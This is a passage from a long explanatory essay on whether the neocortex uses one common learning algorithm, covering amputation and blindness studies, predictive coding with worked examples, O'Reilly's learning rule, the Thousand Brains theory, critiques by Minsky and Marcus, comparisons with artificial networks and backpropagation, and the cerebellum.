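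So every infant may have the link between visual and prefrontal cortex, and vision may weaken it. This counts against blindness creating a wholly new input, and therefore against reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense. It is still compatible with a new computation, because the infants didn't yet have the specialised links found in blind adults, whose language regions at the back of the brain are tied most closely to language regions at the front. Tian's team warns that these regions may lie in different places in infants, which would make specialised links hard to detect. Correlated activity also doesn't show which area influences the other, or whether a third area drives both.

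Bedny and her co-workers now give connections a larger role in their account. In *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) argue that innate connections, experience and a person's needs together determine an area's function. The same connections can lead to different functions, so they still call infant cortex pluripotent, but it can't learn from information that never reaches it.

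In this version, the two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both think that existing connections limit what an area can become, but they disagree about whether the area's own computation also limits it. The common-algorithm claim depends on whether visual cortex can learn to do useful work on language, and depends little on whether the input from language areas is new. The evidence from blind people makes such learning plausible, and it is the best human evidence of cortex taking on a very different task. A more decisive experiment would disrupt a small part of the visual cortex and test whether blind people began to misunderstand complex grammar while still understanding simple sentences and single words.

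### Hands and faces after amputation

Much of the belief in large-scale reorganisation comes from studies of monkeys that lost feeling in a finger or an arm. In the 1980s Michael Merzenich and colleagues mapped the fingers in the somatosensory cortex of adult monkeys and then amputated the middle finger. The neurons that had responded to it began to respond to the fingers on either side. After Merzenich's group cut a nerve that supplies part of the palm, neurons in the deprived area began to respond to the back of the hand. Much of the change was immediate, though the responses took weeks or months to become precise.

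In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues reported a much larger change in macaques that had lost all feeling in one arm about 12 years earlier. The hand area of the monkeys' cortex now responded to touch on the face. The face and hand have separate pathways to the cortex, so the hand area seemed to have gained a new input that had spread a long way across the cortical surface.

Makin and Krakauer give each result a different explanation. The immediate response to the back of the hand must have used existing connections, because new ones can't grow instantly. Later experiments traced the face responses in the hand area to the brainstem. Silencing the brainstem relay for the hand eliminated these responses, but silencing the cortical area for the face did not. Signals from the face had crossed into the hand's pathway below the cortex, and the cortex still received input along its usual route.

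The way researchers draw maps can also exaggerate a change. They often label each spot with the body part that produces the strongest response there, even if others also produce one. In one experiment, researchers numbed a person's index finger and scanned the response to the other four. The thumb and middle finger seemed to have taken over the index finger's territory. But the researchers got the same map when they left the index finger out of the analysis of a scan made before the numbing, so the territory had already been responding to the neighbouring fingers.

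Studies of human amputees have also found much less change than the monkey studies suggested. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) compared 17 amputees with 21 people who had both arms. The centre of the amputees' lip area was an average of 7.8 millimetres closer to the missing hand's area than on the other side of the brain, but the lip area had not spread into the hand area. The size of the shift was unrelated to pain in the missing hand, which an influential theory had attributed to such shifts. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found that amputees still had separate areas for the fingers of the missing hand decades after losing it.

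These studies couldn't compare the maps from before and after amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* by finding people who were about to lose an arm for medical reasons. Over seven years, the team identified 18 potential participants but could complete the tests with only three. It scanned each of them twice before surgery and again three and six months afterwards, then scanned one after a year and a half and another after five years. In the scanner, the participants pursed their lips and tried to move each finger, including, after surgery, the missing ones.

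The maps of the hand and lips hardly changed. Schone's team trained a computer program to tell finger movements apart using brain activity recorded before the operation, then tested it on activity recorded afterwards. At the last scans, its accuracy for movements of the missing fingers was 90%, 67% and 89% in the three people, all well above chance. The lowest figure came from the person scanned after five years, who had also had difficulty moving those fingers before the operation. Lip activity didn't spread into the hand area in any of the three, and their maps looked like those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

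Three people are too few to rule out small changes, and some of the data suggest that activity for the missing fingers became less distinct. The hand area also hadn't lost all its input. All three people could feel their missing hand and try to move it, and muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they tried. Schone and colleagues conclude that signals from elsewhere in the brain can maintain the map. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that losing touch signals from the hand doesn't cause a large takeover in adults, but weaker evidence about what would happen to an area that received no useful signals.

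### Adult maps and infant brains

A stable adult map is equally compatible with areas that have fixed functions and with a general algorithm that learns quickly in infancy and slowly later. By adulthood, the hand area has processed signals from a hand for decades, and the rest of the brain has learned to interpret its activity. The comparison of kittens with adult cats showed that losing the same input can have very different effects at different ages.

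People born without a hand are a more relevant comparison. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* (Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues, 2019) found that amputees kept much of the normal pattern for the missing hand, while people born without the hand showed much less of it. Developing a normal hand map therefore seems to require more than the genetic layout, even if an established map can persist after the hand is lost.

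Other body parts can also use the area if the hand was never there. Root, Muret and colleagues (2022), in *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex*, scanned 21 people born without a hand, 17 amputees and 22 people with both hands as they moved parts of their face. In the people born without a hand, activity for the lips and tongue had shifted towards the missing hand's area, while activity for the forehead, the part of the face closest to the hand in the cortical map, had shifted away from it. The amputees showed little sign of either change.

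If the nearest input spread into cortex that had lost its own, the forehead should have gained the most. Use may explain why it did not, because people born without a hand often hold or manipulate things with their mouth, and hardly anyone does so with their forehead. Root and colleagues note that nobody has yet confirmed this. They also cite evidence that the lip activity in the missing hand's area affects behaviour, which would help to meet the last of Makin and Krakauer's conditions.

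Schone's results therefore can't settle what an infant's cortex can learn. The evidence from people born without a hand suggests that an infant's cortex is more flexible than an adult's. But controlling the lips is similar to controlling the fingers, and both depend on touch and movement. The hand area could adapt to the mouth without being able to learn vision or grammar.

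## What a common cortical algorithm could be

Experiments on rewired, injured and deprived cortex can show that an area has learned to use a new input, but they don't identify the procedure it learned by. Kawakami (2025), in *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*, points out that Vernon Mountcastle never described how a column does all the things people associate with intelligence. The common-algorithm claim would be much stronger if somebody could write the procedure down, show that it learns the kinds of things people learn, and find its parts in living cortex.

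Several researchers have tried to specify a common cortical algorithm, and most of them start from prediction. An animal that predicts what it will see or feel next finds out almost at once whether it was right, so it can correct itself without a teacher. The proposals differ in which neurons carry the prediction, how the cortex detects an error, and how synapses change in response.

### Predictive coding

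In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which each area sends a prediction down to the area below it. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends back only the difference. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes this scheme, called predictive coding, as three steps that are the same at every level:

prediction = *g*(*s*)

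error = *x* − prediction

new *s* = *s* + *α* × *W*<sup>T</sup> × error

Here *x* is the activity in the lower area, *s* is the higher area's estimate of what caused it, and *g* turns the estimate into a prediction. *W* stands for the strengths of the connections that carry the prediction, and the T means the error travels through those connections in reverse. *α* sets the size of each correction.

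Suppose that the lower area signals how bright a room is, and the higher area estimates how many lamps are on. The connection between them has a strength of 2, so each lamp should add two units of brightness. The room's brightness is 4, but signals from elsewhere in the brain suggest that only one lamp is on. The full model treats a departure from that expectation as another error, which pulls the estimate back towards 1:

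new *s* = *s* + 0.1 × [2 × (4 − 2*s*) − (*s* − 1)]

| Round | Estimated lamps | Predicted brightness | Error in brightness | Distance from expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Final | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The estimate settles at 1.8 lamps, between the two lamps suggested by the brightness and the one expected by the rest of the brain. The connection then changes to reduce the remaining error of 0.40. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) derives the learning rule by finding the change that would reduce the total squared error fastest. Under this rule, each connection changes in proportion to the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection grows by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.072, so each lamp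 now counts for 2.072 units of brightness. If the same scene appears again, the error settles at about 0.36.

A real synapse could plausibly follow this rule, because both quantities are available at the synapse itself (*Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, 2025). *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) describes a more biologically realistic version, in which neurons only have to add up their inputs. The reverse connections are harder to explain biologically. In the example, the error travels up through a connection of strength 2 because the prediction travels down through one of strength 2. In a brain these would be different synapses, and something would have to keep their strengths roughly equal.

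After Rao and Ballard trained their model on photographs of natural scenes, its error neurons responded to a short line but much less to a long one that ran beyond their part of the image. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found real neurons in V1 that behave this way. The model's neurons do so because lines in natural scenes usually continue, so a higher area can predict a long line well and little error remains.

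In 2012 André Bastos and colleagues matched the scheme to the canonical microcircuit. In their proposal, as summarised by Das, Ray and Bhattacharya in *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026), neurons in layers II and III compute errors and send them up to the next area, neurons in layers V and VI hold predictions and send them down, and layer IV helps to compare the two. The main evidence from living brains, according to Das and colleagues, is that responses shrink when a stimulus repeats, grow when an unexpected one interrupts a sequence, and occur even when an expected sound fails to arrive. This last response is hard to explain as a simple reaction to input.

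Most of that evidence comes from scans and from sensors outside the skull, which can't show whether particular neurons compute errors. Recordings from neurons in mice are more direct. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the picture while the animals kept running. Some neurons in V1 responded strongly to the mismatch between the running and the frozen picture. But Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued in 2021 that such responses could come from the neurons' ordinary preferences for certain visual features, with no prediction involved.

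Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist with a rival theory, has raised several other objections. He thinks cortical neurons connect too widely for predictions, errors and outcomes to stay in separate channels. He also thinks a weaker response to an expected stimulus could come from neurons adapting to it. Finally, he questions why neurons in higher areas would respond to what is there if areas pass only errors upwards. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the model gives every level an estimate as well as an error. In the lamp example, the errors travel upwards, but the higher area still ends with a number that grows with the number of lamps.

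The larger problem for a common algorithm is that nearly all this evidence concerns sight and hearing. Showing that V1 computes prediction errors wouldn't show that the prefrontal cortex plans the same way. *The Cerebral Cortex*, an introduction to cortical anatomy and function, says that prediction is unlikely to be the only main kind of cortical computation, and that researchers don't agree on what the others are.

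### Learning from the change between prediction and outcome

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) claims that only one current theory, his own, explains cortical learning at every level, from the mathematics down to the chemistry of the synapse. He describes this conclusion as deliberately provocative.

O'Reilly's argument begins with backpropagation, the procedure that trains large language models and nearly every other powerful neural network. It starts from the error at a network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. O'Reilly argues that no other learning method has come close to matching it, so the cortex probably does something similar. In his theory, the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome. The error is the change in their activity between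 the two, so no neuron has to represent it.

The change comes from loops between the cortex and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with many visual and other areas towards the back of the cortex:

1. Many fairly weak connections from layer VI, coming from several areas, drive neurons in the pulvinar. The resulting pattern of activity is the prediction.
2. Certain neurons in layer V of a lower area then fire a burst. They have few connections to the pulvinar, but these are very strong, so they impose a pattern that reflects what actually happened.
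3. The pulvinar sends both patterns, one after the other, back to the areas that made the prediction. Activity in those areas shifts, and the shift spreads through the cortex because most cortical connections run in both directions.
4. Each synapse changes according to how the activity on either side of it shifted.

The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, so it could repeat five times a second. The mediodorsal nucleus, a different part of the thalamus, would do the same job for the frontal cortex, so the theory covers the whole cortex, not only its sensory areas.

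The rule for a single synapse is short. If *x* is the activity of the sending neuron and *y* that of the receiving neuron, then:

change in strength = *x*<sub>outcome</sub> × *y*<sub>outcome</sub> − *x*<sub>prediction</sub> × *y*<sub>prediction</sub>

When a prediction is right, activity stays the same and so does the strength of the synapse, however active the two neurons are. This conflicts with a simpler and older idea, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, that synapses strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, and strengthen most between the most active pairs.

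Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the two rules against each other in slices of mouse brain. O'Reilly was one of the researchers. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, then either kept the rate or switched it for another tenth. They adjusted the electrical current into the receiving neuron to match. After ten repetitions they waited about half an hour and measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse. To compare the rules in the table, 25 pulses a second counts as an activity of 1 and 50 as an activity of 2:

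| Pulses per second | O'Reilly's rule | Total joint activity (Hebb) | Measured strength (before = 1) | Neurons tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | +3 | 5 | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | −3 | 5 | 0.73 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 | 11 |

Synapses strengthened when the rate rose and weakened when it fell, even though total activity was the same. No rule based only on total activity can explain that. The difference between rising and steady activity (1.42 versus 1.09) is less certain, because it is just under twice its standard error and could plausibly be due to chance.

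The slices also came from the hippocampus, an older structure that helps to form memories, and not from the neocortex. O'Reilly expects the same rule in both, but this experiment doesn't test that. It also doesn't test the loops through the thalamus, because the researchers supplied the "prediction" and the "outcome" with electrodes. Jang and colleagues hypothesize that a fast-reacting enzyme that strengthens the synapse competes with a slower one that weakens it. The slower enzyme would still reflect the prediction when the faster one already reflected the outcome. The researchers leave it to later experiments to test whether the enzymes differ in speed this way.

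The rest of the support comes from simulation. O'Reilly's Axon software uses model neurons that fire in pulses, as real ones do, and he reports that it learns a wide range of tasks designed to resemble human cognition. But he bases his claim that error-driven learning can scale up to human intelligence on large language models, which use exact backpropagation on ordinary computer chips. A procedure that approximates backpropagation in a small network may perform increasingly worse than the exact version as the network grows, so the success of language models is not enough to show that Axon would scale too.

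Even in O'Reilly's account, the cortex has more than one learning rule. He accepts evidence that some output neurons in layer V can change quickly after a single experience, using a chemical trace that lasts several seconds. He sees this as a way to put slowly learned knowledge to immediate use. If both rules operate in every area, the cortex could still have a common algorithm, but it would be longer than the equation above.

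### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins's early theory, in *On Intelligence*, relied on a hierarchy in which each region passes a summary up to the next. He and his colleagues at Numenta later proposed that each column does much more. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argued that every column learns complete models of objects, so the cortex has thousands of models of a coffee cup rather than one at the top of a hierarchy.

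A column learns an object as a set of features at locations. Kawakami describes a version with three groups of cells. One group, in layer VI, represents where the finger or eye is on the object. Another, in layer IV, represents the feature it senses there. The third, in layers II and III, represents the object as a whole. When the finger moves, the column adds the movement to the old location to get the new one. It then links the new location to the feature the finger feels there.

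Recognition works by elimination. Suppose someone in the dark touches a familiar object that could be a mug, a bowl or a jug. They can't tell which it is with one finger on the rim, but if they move the finger down the side and find a handle, they can rule out the bowl. Using several fingers reduces the need to move. If one finger's column has narrowed the options to a mug or a jug and another's to a mug or a bowl, the object must be the mug. Hawkins calls this voting, and the columns do it through long-distance connections.

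The learning rule in Kawakami's version connects cells after they have been active together once, and every connection is either absent or present. A column can therefore learn a simple object in a single pass. The column still uses the current location to predict features, but it stores a new feature directly, whereas predictive coding makes small adjustments to thousands of connection strengths to reduce an error.

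Numenta's simulations used 2,400 cells in the feature layer and, in related work, 9,000 to 16,000 in the location layer. They learned and recognised objects made of distinct features at fixed points. A newer system, Monty, is the first full implementation of the theory, and the objects its makers use include simulated household items. These systems show that the procedure works on shapes. Kawakami extended the procedure to judging whether two objects are similar, but he says his setting is restricted and his algorithms have no basis in experiments on brains.

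The biological evidence for Hawkins's proposal is indirect. In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group discovered grid cells in rats. These cells fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves around, which helps it track its position. They are most common in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, but Hawkins suggests that evolution copied their mechanism into every column of the neocortex. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found some support for this in brain scans. A grid-like signal appeared in the frontal cortex when people imagined changing the length of a bird's neck and legs, as if they were moving across a map of possible birds. But a scan averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and nobody has yet shown that columns throughout the cortex contain cells that track a finger's position on a cup.

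The theory depends on columns more than its rivals do, so doubts about whether columns are real working units count against it more. It is also least developed for abstract thought, where a general algorithm would matter most. Hawkins proposes that people think about mathematics or politics by moving through abstract spaces the way a finger moves over a cup. The bird experiment makes this less far-fetched, but Numenta's published models of columns deal mainly with physical objects.

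### Tests that could separate the candidates

A model can match the brain's responses without using the brain's algorithm. For example, a learning program trained on photographs often develops units that respond to edges at particular angles, as V1 neurons do. *The Cerebral Cortex* mentions one such method, independent component analysis, which uses statistics to split a signal into parts that vary independently. It has little in common with any theory described here. Many different learning methods arrive at edges because edges are an efficient way to describe natural scenes.

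It would be more useful to record neurons in situations where the theories make different predictions. If an animal expects one sound and hears another, predictive coding requires some neurons to respond mainly to the difference. O'Reilly's theory requires the same neurons to represent first the expected sound and then the actual one. Hawkins's theory requires that, when an animal explores an object, some cells respond to where it is touching the object, regardless of what it feels there. Researchers could call the procedure supported by these tests a common algorithm only if they found the same result in frontal areas as in sensory ones.

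### Minsky's many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky thought that no such algorithm exists. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a collection of many simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place. No agent is intelligent on its own. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* quotes his conclusion that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle."

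Minsky later supported this by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with significantly different structures. Michael Nielsen answers in the same appendix that these differences might arise from shared principles, just as comets and planets move differently under the same gravity. A more specific answer is that many of the structures Minsky counted lie outside the neocortex, since a nucleus is a cluster of neurons typically found deep in the brain. His argument could therefore be right about the brain as a whole but wrong about the cortex.

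The agents he describes also belong to an adult mind, and one learning procedure could produce separate circuits for finding, grasping and placing blocks. The diversity counts against a common algorithm only if it is in the learning procedures or present before any learning.

### Ten computations and one reply

In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean applied the argument for diversity to the cortex itself. They argued that decades of searching had produced no agreement on what the canonical circuit computes, and suggested that the cortex might instead be made from a varied set of reusable building blocks. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks as a complete account of the mind. Marblestone was then at MIT. Dean had helped to defend the Single Algorithm Hypothesis only two years earlier.

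*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, which accompanied the article, lists ten computations that may need different circuits, including recognising patterns, holding information in mind, making decisions, directing signals from one area to another and putting events in order. It suggests that sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, the prefrontal cortex in storing and directing information, and the motor cortex in producing sequences. To explain why the areas look so similar, it proposes that molecular labels could guide the last stage of wiring, producing different circuits from neurons with the same shapes in the same layers. It calls the list preliminary and commits to the general strategy, not to the particular entries.

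In a 2020 post, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety research, took up the list as a challenge and replied to each item. He assumed that the cortex learns a huge number of small models, each of which predicts when other models or incoming signals will be active. Models that make compatible predictions can combine, so a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" can form a model of a purple jar. He later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes and confusions, though he left it online. His replies are still useful because they show which items a defender of a single algorithm can answer easily and which are harder to answer.

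One item is working memory, the ability to hold something like a telephone number in mind for a few seconds. Marcus and colleagues suggest that it needs networks in the prefrontal cortex that keep themselves active. Byrnes replied that models fade gradually when they are no longer in use, though he admitted that he hadn't looked into it. His idea fits well with the evidence that stronger local excitation makes activity last longer in frontal areas. If he is right, working memory would need only different settings of the common algorithm. Marcus's group mentions another possible setting, how synapses respond to repeated use. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly, but some in the frontal cortex grow stronger, which may help to sustain activity. However, fading doesn't explain how people can keep one number in mind, ignore another and then replace the first at will, which requires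 some control over what enters and leaves memory.

Byrnes assigned much of another item, decision making, to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that learn which patterns of cortical activity lead to reward and strengthen them. Marcus's group also gives the basal ganglia a role, so the two sides are close here. But this reply preserves the idea of a common algorithm by moving a difficult computation out of the cortex, and a designer would still have to build that computation.

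The hardest item is variable binding, which means attaching a particular value to a role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence. A simple sum shows why it is a problem. Let "dog" be 3 and "man" be 5. If the brain just added its signals together, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would both come to 8. One solution, used in a family of models that Marcus's group cites, is to multiply each word by a code for its role. If the subject is (1, 0) and the object is (0, 1), then:

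dog bites man = 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5)

man bites dog = 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 3)

Marcus's group describes several other possible mechanisms. In one, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address that selects which other part should store or release its contents. In another, neurons for a role and neurons for its value fire in rhythm. The group says nobody knew whether the brain has the precise connections that the multiplication scheme needs.

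In Byrnes's example, "You jump", a model for "you" predicts a noun, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third predicts that a noun before a verb will be its subject, so the three combine into the sentence. This works for one noun, but in "man bites dog" both nouns are active at once, and the combined model has to record which of them is the subject. His scheme might be able to learn this, but he didn't explain how, and he said he hadn't thought about it in depth.

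Developments since 2014 have helped his side more than the details of his reply did. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean wrote that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning or in understanding language, and they took this as evidence that a uniform architecture couldn't cover those abilities. Large language models, which consist mostly of one repeated block, have since weakened much of that argument. They can evidently distinguish men who bite dogs from dogs that bite men. But their designers built into each block a mechanism called attention, which uses the content of words to determine which earlier ones influence the current one. Attention resembles an item on Marcus's list, the directing of signals. So language models show that one repeated design can handle variable binding, and that it helps to build in the right kind of operation.

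### What artificial neural networks add

A short program can produce a very large trained network. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a well-known example called nanoGPT, which trains language models like GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. About 300 lines of code define the network and about 300 more train it. At roughly 40 bytes a line:

600 lines × 40 bytes = 24 kilobytes

124 million weights × 2 bytes = 248 megabytes

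The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, is therefore about 10,000 times as long as the program that trains it. The largest version has around 1.5 billion weights and needs the same program with a few settings changed, which raises the ratio to about 125,000. The extra information comes from the training text and the weights' random starting values.

As with Ray Kurzweil's million lines of code, the count leaves out the libraries the program calls. Those are enormous, but most of their code exists to make the calculations fast on particular chips. Karpathy also wrote a bare version of backpropagation in about 100 lines. So at least one kind of capable learner has a short description. Predictive coding also has a short description. *ePC* (2025) uses nine lines of pseudo-code to set the errors to zero, calculate each layer's prediction and add up the total error.

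The same learning method also works for very different tasks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) mentions networks that hold conversations, generate realistic pictures, beat world champions at chess and Go, and predict the structures of almost all known proteins. O'Reilly says that backpropagation trains essentially every powerful type of modern network. Alex Zhu argued in 2020 that the existence of such general procedures makes it more plausible that the cortex uses one. But evolution could instead have produced a dozen specialised procedures that each worked well enough.

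The common method also varies from one system to another. Networks for images have often used connections that detect the same small pattern anywhere in a picture. AlphaFold has parts designed around the geometry of proteins, and the Go programs combined a network with a search through possible moves. Designers also chose a different goal for each system, such as predicting the next word or winning the game, and the brain has its own built-in training signals. One learning rule with different wiring, settings and goals is much closer to the weak version of the common-algorithm claim than to the strong one.

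#### Data and tuning

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A common estimate is that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even after adjusting for the length of tokens, that is around 100,000 times as much language. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also sees, touches and acts on the things people talk about, and Llama 3 learned facts about far more subjects than any child does. But the gap is so large that the brain probably has either a more efficient learning procedure or a better starting point.

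A better starting point would have to fit in the genome. The genome couldn't store the contents of trillions of words, but it could encode the useful wiring that Anthony Zador emphasises. If this wiring explains the brain's advantage, part of the brain's efficiency comes from specific design, which proponents of a common algorithm tend to play down. If the advantage lies in the learning procedure instead, the cortex may use a general algorithm that engineers haven't discovered. We can't tell from current networks which explanation is right.

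The same algorithm can work or fail depending on a single setting. In the lamp example, *α* was 0.1 and the estimate moved halfway to its final value in each round. With *α* at 0.4, the estimate jumps back and forth between 1 and 2.6 lamps forever. At 0.5, it goes from 1 to 3, then to 0, then to 4.5, and gets worse with every round. Large networks have many such settings, and engineers spend a lot of time adjusting them, choosing the data and restarting failed training runs.

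The history of backpropagation suggests that finding the algorithm may not be the hard part. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published their influential paper on it in 1986, but according to Quanta Magazine, networks with dozens or hundreds of layers became practical only in the 2010s, when programmers could run many calculations at once on suitable chips. The procedure was public for about 25 years before it produced most of the results that now make it look so general. A designer who learned the cortex's algorithm tomorrow might face a similar wait for useful results.

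Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate the behaviour of a single biological neuron. Some of what engineers do with many units and a learning rule may therefore happen inside individual cells.

#### Whether brains approximate backpropagation

If the cortex learned by something close to backpropagation, the success of artificial networks would be direct evidence about what it can do. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, argued in 1989 that real neurons couldn't work this way. The difficulty appears even in a chain of two connections with strengths *a* and *b*:

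output = *b* × *a* × input

correction to *a* = learning rate × error × *b* × input

In a chain of neurons, the right correction for the first synapse depends on the strength of the second, which belongs to a different cell, and on an error that appears only at the end of the chain. The brain has no obvious way to send this information back to the first synapse.

Researchers have since found several ways around the problem. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn some tasks when errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. Das and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that predictive coding, using only local information, can approximate backpropagation's corrections and match them exactly under certain conditions. In O'Reilly's theory, two-way connections solve the problem because they carry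 a change at the output back to the earlier neuron and alter its activity. Simulations described by IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, suggest that this type of learning can evolve quickly from simple rules that never calculate a correction explicitly. Backpropagation, or something near it, is therefore no longer biologically implausible, but none of this work shows that brains use it.

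Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain may do something better than backpropagation. Suppose a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish, but an injured ear keeps it from hearing anything. Backpropagation would weaken the connections between the sight of the river and the expected sound. Because the expected smell depends on some of the same connections, the bear would also come to expect a weaker smell of fish. In predictive coding, activity settles before connections change, as the lamp estimate settled before its connection grew. This lets the network correct the expectation of sound while protecting the expectation of smell. In the researchers' simulations, such networks learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples.

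Researchers have only begun to test these theories with recordings from the neocortex. Any algorithm closely related to backpropagation has to send different corrections to different neurons, whereas a simple reward signal would be the same for all of them. For a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues trained mice to control a display with the activity of a few chosen neurons, some of which moved it towards the goal and others away from it. Signals in the neurons' outer dendrites differed according to each cell's assigned role. This is good evidence that individual cortical neurons can receive their own learning signals, at least in the one area they studied. The result fits backpropagation, predictive coding and O'Reilly's theory about equally well.

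## What the rest of the brain contributes

Even if the cortex ran one algorithm everywhere, it would be only part of the brain's design. O'Reilly's theory relies on loops through the thalamus, and Byrnes assigns much of decision making to the basal ganglia. The cerebellum repeats one circuit even more regularly than the cortex does, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain very little repeated circuitry.

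### The cerebellum

Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are among the smallest in the brain. They belong to a circuit that repeats across the whole cerebellar surface:

1. Mossy fibres bring in signals from the senses, the spinal cord and, by way of the brainstem, the cortex.
2. Each granule cell combines signals from about four mossy fibres. Its axon then passes through the dendrites of hundreds of much larger neurons, the Purkinje cells.
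3. Each Purkinje cell receives synapses from more than 100,000 granule cells. It inhibits neurons deeper in the cerebellum, which send signals to the rest of the brain.
4. A single climbing fibre winds around each Purkinje cell and can make it fire strongly.

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that climbing fibres carry a training signal. Blinking is the best-studied example. An experimenter plays a tone to a rabbit, then blows a puff of air at its eye. The puff makes climbing fibres fire, which weakens the synapses from granule cells that the tone had activated. After many repetitions, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells fall silent. Those cells normally hold back the blink, so the rabbit closes its eye just before the puff arrives. This account is probably incomplete, because in 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues reported that mice whose synapses couldn't weaken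 in this way still learned several movement tasks normally.

The huge number of granule cells may make learning easier. Suppose a Purkinje cell should respond to signal A or signal B, but not to both together. If it can only add up A and B, no pair of connection strengths will work, because strengths that produce a response to each signal alone produce a bigger response to both. A granule cell that fires only when both signals are active solves the problem, with inhibitory neurons supplying the minus sign:

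response = A + B − 2 × (A and B together)

The response is 1 when either signal is present alone and 0 when both are present. A hundred mossy fibres can form 3.9 million groups of four, so a large population of granule cells will probably include many useful combinations.

Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he revised in January 2026, that chance must determine the details of these connections. He puts the number of granule cells at 50 billion. Suppose each of them took its four inputs from 1,000 nearby fibres. Each choice would need about 10 bits, so a full list would need:

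50 billion × 4 × 10 bits = 2 trillion bits

That is more than 300 times what the genome can hold. Byrnes adds that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body, a structure that mixes signals in a similar way. If the mixing is random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals can't use them until they have learned which ones matter.

The cerebellum is therefore a good example of a large structure with a short recipe. It takes part in movement, language, thought and emotion, and some researchers think it performs one operation, a "universal cerebellar transform", in all of them. The circuit does vary a little, because Purkinje cells form stripes that differ in the proteins they make and in how fast they fire. Researchers haven't agreed on whether the cerebellum performs the same operation everywhere, or whether the cortex does.

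But even if the cortex has only one learning algorithm, the cerebellum would add at least one more. Granule cells don't excite one another, so the cerebellar surface lacks the loops of excitation that amplify and hold signals in the cortex. The cerebellum's training signal also appears to arrive on a separate fibre for each Purkinje cell. Rabbits can still learn the blink after surgeons remove their neocortex, so the cerebellum doesn't depend on the cortex for this learning.

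A designer might be able to leave the cerebellum out. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She hadn't walked until she was seven, and her gait was still unsteady and her speech slightly slurred. Byrnes points out that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job, and infers that general intelligence doesn't require it. That inference is reasonable for a minimal level of ability, but damage to the cerebellum often impairs planning and language as well as movement, so leaving it out would probably weaken those abilities.

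### Cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem

The hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure just below the thalamus, regulates hunger, body temperature, hormones and mating, among other things. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes. Both contain many nuclei, which are small groups of neurons with different functions.

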